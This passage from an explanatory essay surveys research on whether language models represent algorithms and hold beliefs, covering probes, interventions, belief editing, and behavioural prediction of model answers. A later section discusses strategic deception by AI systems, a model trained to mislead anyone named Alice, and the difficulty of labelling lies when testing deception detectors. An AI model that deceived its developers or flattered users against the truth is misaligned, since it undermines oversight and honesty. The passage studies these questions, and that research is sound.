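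Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models. In one of their sentences, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds which name is repeated as the giver and outputs the other. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect scores on untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

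A successful swap is therefore not enough to show that a network follows an algorithm. But if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss anything the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm when a map between the two passes the test, because the map gives researchers exact control over the network in terms of the algorithm. But they think such a claim can be true without being a good explanation. People almost always want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map doesn't help with that.

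They also remark that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with complicated networks. This is true of only one algorithm for the two-pair task, the one that copies the first shape and does everything else in one step. Its score stayed at about 50%, and further experiments suggested that the map was too small. Sutter and colleagues could learn the maps for more interesting algorithms, so the practical difficulty of finding contrived maps does little to rule them out. Researchers need to restrict the maps deliberately, and there are three main ways to do so.

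**Linearity.** Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use whatever a linear map can read. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complicated map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model uses and stores nonlinearly. However, they describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a list of activations stores the symbol and its size stores the position. Researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss this. A linear map can also fail because researchers are looking for the wrong variables. If they had looked only for black and white pieces in the Othello network, they would have concluded that it did not store the board linearly. Linear maps can also compute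 the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network, since some of Sutter and colleagues' linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

**Simplicity.** Preferring simple algorithms and maps excludes the contrived cases without banning nonlinear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks, like people, tend to learn short descriptions of their data. If so, a network is more likely to have learned a simple algorithm than a complicated one. The preference also allows for mistakes. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for the two pairs, except that it treats one pair of different shapes as a match. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network has made no mistake. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm,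 although it fits slightly worse. We then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

**Generalisation.** Researchers can also require a map to work on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their contrived maps on sentences with entirely new names, the scores were low, which suggests that the maps had memorised names instead of finding a step in the network's method. The same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), where variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle variations of a task, such as prices in a different currency. A map may also fail on new inputs because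 the network itself has switched to another method.

Generalisation seems the best of the three criteria, because a linear or simple map can still fail to generalise, and whether it fails does not depend on which maps anyone prefers. Linearity is a sensible place to start, and simplicity helps to choose among maps that generalise equally well. Researchers still have to decide which new cases matter, and that depends on what the claim is for, but they can decide before they see the results.

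### A network that predicts Life

The same tests would apply to a network trained on Life, and the training task would matter a lot. A network trained to predict the next generation of a grid could do so perfectly without responding to gliders as such, because each cell's next state depends on only nine cells. A probe might still find gliders, as it can in the Simulator. Even an intervention could mislead, because replacing one glider with another inside the network might only change the values it stores for individual cells.

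A better candidate would be a network that has to predict the grid 40 generations ahead in one pass. Applying the rule 40 times could take more layers than the network has, whereas a glider with a clear path just moves ten cells along the diagonal. Researchers could train a probe to read a glider's direction, check that it does much better than the same probe on an untrained network, and then change how the direction is encoded inside the network. If the predicted glider moves to the other diagonal, the rest of the forecast stays the same, and the change also works for gliders in places missing from the probe's training data, then the network is using a state that corresponds to the glider as a whole.

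The glider with the sixth cell would then give us a natural example of an error. If the same state appears and the network forecasts a glider ten cells away, the forecast will be wrong, because the pattern actually turns into a U. Removing that state should remove the false glider from the forecast. We could then explain the mistake by saying that the network represented a glider where there was none.

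## Judging whether a language model has beliefs

Suppose someone describes the glider with the sixth cell to a chatbot and asks whether the pattern will travel. The chatbot says it will, but the pattern turns into a U. It is unclear whether anything believes this false answer. The chatbot may have got Life wrong, it may have guessed, or it may be following an earlier instruction to play someone who knows nothing about Life.

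A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to hold conversations. The model takes text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anyone who thinks the resulting sentence expresses a belief has to say whose belief it is before testing the claim.

### Whose belief it would be

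The network's weights, which store what it learned in training, are one candidate for what might have beliefs. Another is a single conversation, which consists of the weights and the text so far. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists two more that Chalmers considers: the hardware, and virtual copies of the model that may run across several machines. Hardware is a poor candidate because one machine can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

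Whether we treat the network or each conversation as the agent affects the verdict. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein imagine asking GPT-4 for poetry one day and a game of chess the next. If the network is the agent, its goals seem to change overnight, but if each conversation is a separate agent, one wants to write a poem and the other wants to win at chess.

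The choice also matters for an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that people believe something only if they could give it up in response to strong evidence. The weights do not change during a conversation, so on her view they hold no beliefs while people use the chatbot. But if a user explains what the sixth cell does, the chatbot's later answers in that conversation may change. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that, on Helton's argument, a model could have active beliefs, in its activations, even if it has no stored ones.

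The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. He and his colleagues later suggested keeping the words but applying them to a character that the chatbot plays. The character may believe that the six-cell pattern will travel, even if the network believes nothing.

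Their example is a guessing game in which a person normally thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have picked anything. If we ask it to reveal the object, then rerun the conversation from the same point, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. In that case, there was no fact about which object the character had in mind.

Researchers can measure how far a conversation settles a model's answers and how far it leaves them open. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about cases such as whether a patient had kidney disease. Each model reasoned about 30 cases in each of three subjects, five separate times per case, without having to give a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which produced 750 answers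 per model and subject. Typically, about half the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to predict others. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning were usually better predictors. So the same network tends to express similar opinions about a case in different conversations, but differences in its reasoning make those opinions differ. A claim about what "the model" believes is safer if the model's answers on that subject are consistent across conversations.

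### Looking for belief inside the network

One way to find out how strongly a person believes something is to pay them for accurate forecasts. Suppose they report a probability *x*, and we pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not. If they really believe it to degree *q*, they can expect:

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*x* − *q*)² dollars

The last term is smallest when *x* equals *q*, so reporting your actual confidence gives the highest expected payment. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents for reporting 70% but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain.

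Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They also thought that models did too little for anyone to work out their beliefs from behaviour alone. But researchers can read and change every activation, so they recommend looking for an internal *tag* that marks sentences as true or false, or gives a degree of confidence, and that helps to determine the output. They set four conditions, all of which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

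| Condition | How to test it | How a tag can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | compare the tag with settled facts that the network should have learned | it does no better than chance |
| Coherence | compare sentences with their negations, rewordings and combinations | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out as true |
| Uniformity | find the tag using one subject and read it in another | it works for numbers but not for cities |
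| Use | switch the tag and see whether performance gets worse | the answers stay the same |

A network can satisfy **accuracy** without being right about everything. We start with obvious facts and leave disputed questions until later, as we would with a stranger whose language we don't speak. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a network trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods. But reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a network's success.

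An accurate probe may still have found something other than belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would get about 50%), even with some training on other negated sentences.

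Adding negations to the data is easy, but separating truth from being widely believed or easy to check online is harder. We could test false sentences that many people believe, such as "Napoleon was unusually short". But if the tag marks this sentence as true, it may be tracking popular opinion, or the network may hold the same false belief.

Researchers can test for **coherence** without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent network should not assign a probability of 90% to both "odd" and "even". The condition is too weak by itself, because everything that is true in a consistent work of fiction is also coherent.

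**Uniformity** is in doubt too. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a network's activations that separates true from false sentences about cities could change when the sentences contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against a single tag for truth. They also describe uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the available methods. If someone finds a rule for where the network stores the tag for each kind of sentence, the same network could pass a test it used to fail. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't track truth, because the failure may reflect the limits of current probes.

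To test **use**, researchers could switch the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the tag. But true beliefs are as useful to liars as to honest speakers, so predicting the effect of a switch also requires some idea of the model's goals. Use is therefore harder to test in a language model than in the Othello network, which only had to predict legal moves.

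### Logging whole thoughts

Even a perfect tag for truth would leave out much of what people want to know. If a network's representations of "stop" and "glider" are both active, the network might be representing that a glider has stopped or that it should stop one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore proposes explaining AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is what a sentence states, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

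His long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second system would list the first one's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him.

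Existing methods produce only parts of such a log. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to read names, another to read countries and a third to read which went together, which let them recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method finds only the kinds of statement it was trained to find. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a long list with few active entries, can turn up concepts that researchers didn't think to look for. Researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million entries, about 100 of them active at a time, and one entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. An active entry shows that a concept is present, but not that the model believes anything about it. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers notes that it often misstates or omits what produced the answer.

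Editing a network is a more direct test of whether it holds a belief. Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations in a middle layer that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the network so that it produced "Rome" instead. The edited network also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit affected more than one sentence. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both, so the implanted fact fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. Researchers could next argue with the edited model to test whether its answers about the implanted fact change more easily than its answers about facts from its original training.

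Chalmers thinks a thought log need not settle whether an AI system has a mind. He counts a thermostat's record of the temperature as a *generalized* propositional attitude, which is enough to explain what the thermostat does. When a language model's answer changes with the prompt, he suggests treating this like Schwitzgebel's cases that fall between believing and not believing.

### Judging by behaviour

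*Interpretationists* such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether producing text is enough behaviour for a language model to have beliefs. They argue that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs, and that engineers have already connected a language model to a robot arm that can fetch a bag of crisps.

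They regard instability as a more serious problem. A slight change in wording can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as serving a steady goal. One reply is that each conversation is a separate agent. Another is that all the conversations serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model does not always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent evidence for the goal. Otherwise, it could explain away any inconsistency, just as a contrived combination of beliefs and goals can fit any behaviour.

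Games provide some evidence of planning. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to share some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more after playing the other role. That could reflect a belief about what the other player wants, or the earlier text might have influenced the offer without any such belief. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that the evidence for beliefs and desires was suggestive but not decisive.

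Chalmers proposes a weaker notion, *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing that *p*, whether or not it really believes it. Congdon objects that this only postpones the question, since we eventually need to know whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. That is true if we want to know whether the model has a mind, but quasi-beliefs are enough for predicting what it will do next, provided that there are limits on how its behaviour can be interpreted.

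### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder tested a strict version of this idea. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about that patient.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects. The subjects were kidney disease, Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify hidden werewolves), and forecasts of which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average. They used sixteen prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

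Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance of illness is *p* should accept if *pr* − (1 − *p*) is positive, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that wins two points is therefore worth taking when *p* is above 33.3%. A model should also say yes above this threshold if the prompt states it directly, or if missing an ill patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

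The researchers assumed that each case gave the model a hidden degree of belief *z*, and related it to each yes-or-no answer with this formula:

ln(odds of answering yes) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

They fitted α and β separately for each prompt and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. Without such limits, one number could encode any pattern of answers. If α is 5.5 and β is 4, for example, a model with a 10% belief recommends screening about 4% of the time, and one with a 30% belief about 90% of the time.

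For new cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their squared errors were 60% to 90% smaller than those from always predicting the average answer. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible formula made almost no difference.

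Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent question about screening, but this instability largely disappeared in the strongest models. In those models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers. The predictions also held up when the researchers fitted the formula on two subjects and tested it on the third.

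This is much better evidence than was available in 2024, and it shows that instability is not inevitable in language models. But it is evidence for only part of what a belief does. A program that calculated a patient's risk from a medical formula and compared it with the stated threshold would pass the test perfectly. The prompts also supplied the goal and each asked for a single decision, so the test did not check whether a model would act on the same belief over a long task. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

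### Lies, mistakes and characters

A person who says something false is lying only if they believe it is false. The same applies to a language model, so calling its output a lie implies a claim about its beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is a problem for safety research. Developers want to detect when a model is trying to deceive them, but to test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

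Smith and colleagues are concerned with *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door to get into the garden only because whining has worked before. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

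Role-play makes the labels harder to assign. One prompt from MASK, a set of tests for lying, tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and that security has been breached. The president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but if the model was writing fiction, it was not trying to deceive anyone.

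Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such instructions were likely to come up in ordinary use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real instructions. When they asked Gemini who had probably written the prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. The questions may themselves have suggested that the prompts were artificial, as Smith and colleagues point out, but the stage directions appeared without any such question.

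In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen through many attempts to make it stop, although strong evidence could change its answer. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and the character in a MASK prompt almost always disappeared when they told the model to stop role-playing. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

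Whether "I am Qwen" is a lie then depends on whose beliefs count:

| Who or what has the belief | What it might believe | How to describe "I am Qwen" |
|---|---|---|
| The network | that it is Gemini | false, and a lie if it knowingly gives the wrong name |
| The conversation | that it is Qwen, because the instructions said so | an honest mistake |
| A character in a story | that it is Qwen | true within the story |

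The last two rows are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. A model that readily drops a character may have known it was acting, or it may have changed its mind when someone told it to stop. A model that refuses to drop a character may also be acting, if it is following instructions very strictly. Smith and colleagues' comparison with "pretend" counts against that explanation for Qwen, but it is only one case.

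Even if researchers look only for statements that a model believes to be false, without asking whether it aims to deceive, they still have to know what it believes in that context. Normally they could ask the model the same question in several ways and compare the answers. But a model that is keeping up a lie may give consistent answers.

### Whether prediction leaves room for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein quote Shanahan's reason for doubting that a basic language model knows anything: "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that a system's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and keeping track of many truths helped them do that. A network that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook might likewise benefit from representing some physics.

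This reply shows that a predictor *could* have beliefs, and the Othello network shows that prediction can lead a network to represent the state of a board. But a sceptic can strengthen the argument by pointing out that much of the text a language model learns from contains mistakes, fiction and disagreements. The network has to track one view to continue an article by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and another to continue an astronomy textbook. It could represent all these views without holding any of them.

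The argument seems right about a network trained only to continue text. It is weaker for a chatbot, because further training rewards some answers over others, and often rewards true ones. If one point of view then guides the chatbot's answers on many subjects and in many conversations, that point of view is more plausibly the chatbot's own. The consistency Smolin and Wilder found in the strongest models fits this. But the Qwen experiment suggests that instructions can still replace part of that point of view, so the sceptic's argument limits what we can infer from a few answers in one conversation.

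Another objection is that text alone never connects words with things, since a network may have read about cats but never seen one. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people who had seen cats produced the text, and that some models now also learn from images. Whether this indirect connection through text is enough depends on the theory of content, but the objection would not apply to every belief. Text can describe a Life grid completely, so a model doesn't need to see the grid to be right or wrong about a glider.

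### What follows on each route

On either approach, a single false answer is weak evidence of a false belief, because a belief should also show up when the question is worded differently. Both approaches also allow beliefs to be a matter of degree and to differ between conversations. They disagree about the following claims:

| Claim | Internal approach | Behavioural approach |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest models have degrees of belief about the cases in Smolin and Wilder's tests | open until someone finds a state that meets the four conditions | well supported |
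| A lookup table with the same answers would have the same beliefs | no | yes, if only behaviour counts |
| An accurate probe has found a belief | only if the other conditions also hold | not without a matching pattern in behaviour |

The failed probes are compatible with the successful predictions, because the probes came from earlier models and a model may behave consistently without having a single tag for truth. Researchers could use the behavioural results to search a strong model for a state that varies with its inferred degree of belief, then change that state and check whether all sixteen answers change to match.

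The same combination might help with the Qwen case. Researchers could first find a state that tracks which model Gemini takes itself to be in ordinary conversations, and then read that state while the model claims to be Qwen. If the state still indicates Gemini, and the model relies on it for other decisions in the same conversation, there is a good case that the claim contradicts a belief. If the state has switched to Qwen, the instructions have probably changed the belief. This works only if the state means the same thing in both kinds of conversation, so uniformity matters even to someone who judges beliefs mainly by behaviour.
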